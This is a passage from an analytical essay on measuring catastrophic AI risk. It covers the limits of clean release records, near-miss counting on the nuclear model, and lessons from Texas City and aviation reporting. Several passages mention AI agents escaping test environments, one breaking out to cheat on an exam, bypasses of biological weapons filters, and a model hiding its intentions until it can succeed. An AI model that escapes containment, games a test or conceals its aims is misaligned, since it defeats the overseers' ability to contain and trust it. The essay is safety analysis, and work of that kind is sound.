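p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

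| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest chance per release still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten clean releases can't rule out a 26% chance of catastrophe per release. There may be excellent reasons to think the risk is tiny, but they have to come from evidence other than the release record. Ten clean releases would happen 90% of the time if the risk were 1% per release and 60% of the time if it were 5%, so the record does little to distinguish the two. Even 300 clean releases couldn't rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe per release, which is far more than most people would accept.

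The calculation also overstates the evidence, because successive models are not independent. A developer usually builds a new model with much of the same data, code and training methods as the last one, and protects it with similar filters. An undiscovered flaw in a shared filter would be present in all ten models. Suppose the ten releases belong to two families, and the members of each family are so alike that either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would. The record then amounts to two observations, and the highest chance of catastrophe compatible with it is 78%.

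Successive models are not comparable either, since each is usually more capable than the last. Nine models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon would have clean records even without safeguards. If the tenth can help, those records don't show whether its safeguards work, so the developer has only one relevant release and the formula allows any chance up to 95%. A recent release has also had little time to cause harm, and people can keep using a model with public weights for years, with software that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

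A new frontier model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, and so cause harm in ways that the record of earlier models could not have included. Waymo's pooled mileage also covers several software releases, but a new release usually does the same job as the old one, on much the same streets and among much the same pedestrians.

Deliberate attackers make past incident rates an even poorer guide. They look for the weakest safeguard, and the number of attempts depends on what people think a model can do. Attackers may make almost no attempts while models are too weak to be worth the trouble, and then many once one attack succeeds, so the rate could jump without any change to the model.

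A historical record has already failed in this way in aviation. Before September 2001, American flight crews learned to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had mostly wanted to land and negotiate. The advice suited those hijackers but was disastrously wrong for attackers who wanted to crash the plane. Records of past AI misuse are still worth keeping, since many criminals reuse methods that work, but these records can't establish the limits of what a new kind of attacker will try.

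### Whether near misses can fill the gap

If catastrophes are too rare to count, developers could count events that might have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors since 1979. When a fault occurs at a power plant, the commission's analysts calculate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core, given how often the remaining safeguards fail. They class the fault as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. A plant can therefore record many precursors in a year without releasing any radiation.

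The same approach would divide an AI catastrophe into steps. In a hypothetical record of 10,000 test runs, agents escape from the test environment in 20 and break into an outside company in two of those, without serious damage in either case. The chance of an escape is about 0.2% per run, and the chance that an escape leads to a break-in is about 10%. Multiplying the two gives a rate of one break-in per 5,000 runs, which the developer can track and try to reduce.

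The probability of the last step remains almost unknown. By the same formula as for two releases, two break-ins without serious damage are compatible with a 78% chance that the next one causes it. Nuclear analysts can fill such gaps with test data on pumps and valves, but AI researchers have much less evidence for estimating what an escaped agent would do next. A precursor count can therefore show whether the early safeguards are getting better or worse, but not the absolute risk of a catastrophe.

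A more basic objection is that lesser harms may have different causes from catastrophes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. An independent panel that investigated BP's safety culture found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. But those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls, and preventing falls does little to prevent a tower from overfilling.

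This objection applies to much of what AI incident databases contain. When a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a model invented, the fault is the model's tendency to make things up. Fixing that fault would not stop a competent model from helping a terrorist, and might make its help more reliable. A model that deliberately hid its intentions until it could succeed would be an even bigger problem for this method, because it would produce no near misses while it waited.

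The best reply also comes from Texas City, where flammable vapour escaped at least eight times in the decade before the 2005 explosion, each time from the vent system that later failed. These near misses were relevant because they involved equipment that had to work to prevent the disaster. People could tell from them that the vent was unsafe without knowing what would cause the next release.

Developers can choose AI precursors on the same principle, by counting failures of safeguards that would also have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to cheat on an exam has to get through the same barrier as one trying to escape human control, so the July incident was informative about containment whatever the agents' motives. Successful bypasses of a biological weapons filter also qualify, even if the person responsible was only curious. Invented court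 cases are not precursors in this sense, although they may deserve a separate count.

This principle leaves some dangers with hardly any precursors. A group that gets dangerous advice from a model and then fails in the laboratory may go unnoticed. For biological weapons, developers therefore have to rely more on staged attacks and on tests of what novices can do with a model's help, and they should take little reassurance from the absence of reported near misses.

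People also have to be willing to report near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system has revealed many hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, its totals don't show how often incidents happen. AI regulators could require a count of a few clear events, such as escapes from containment, and provide a confidential channel for everything else. Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that developers could pool and anonymise some reports would suit the confidential channel. The mandatory count would have to include each developer's name and number of runs, or it would have the same gap as NHTSA's crash data.
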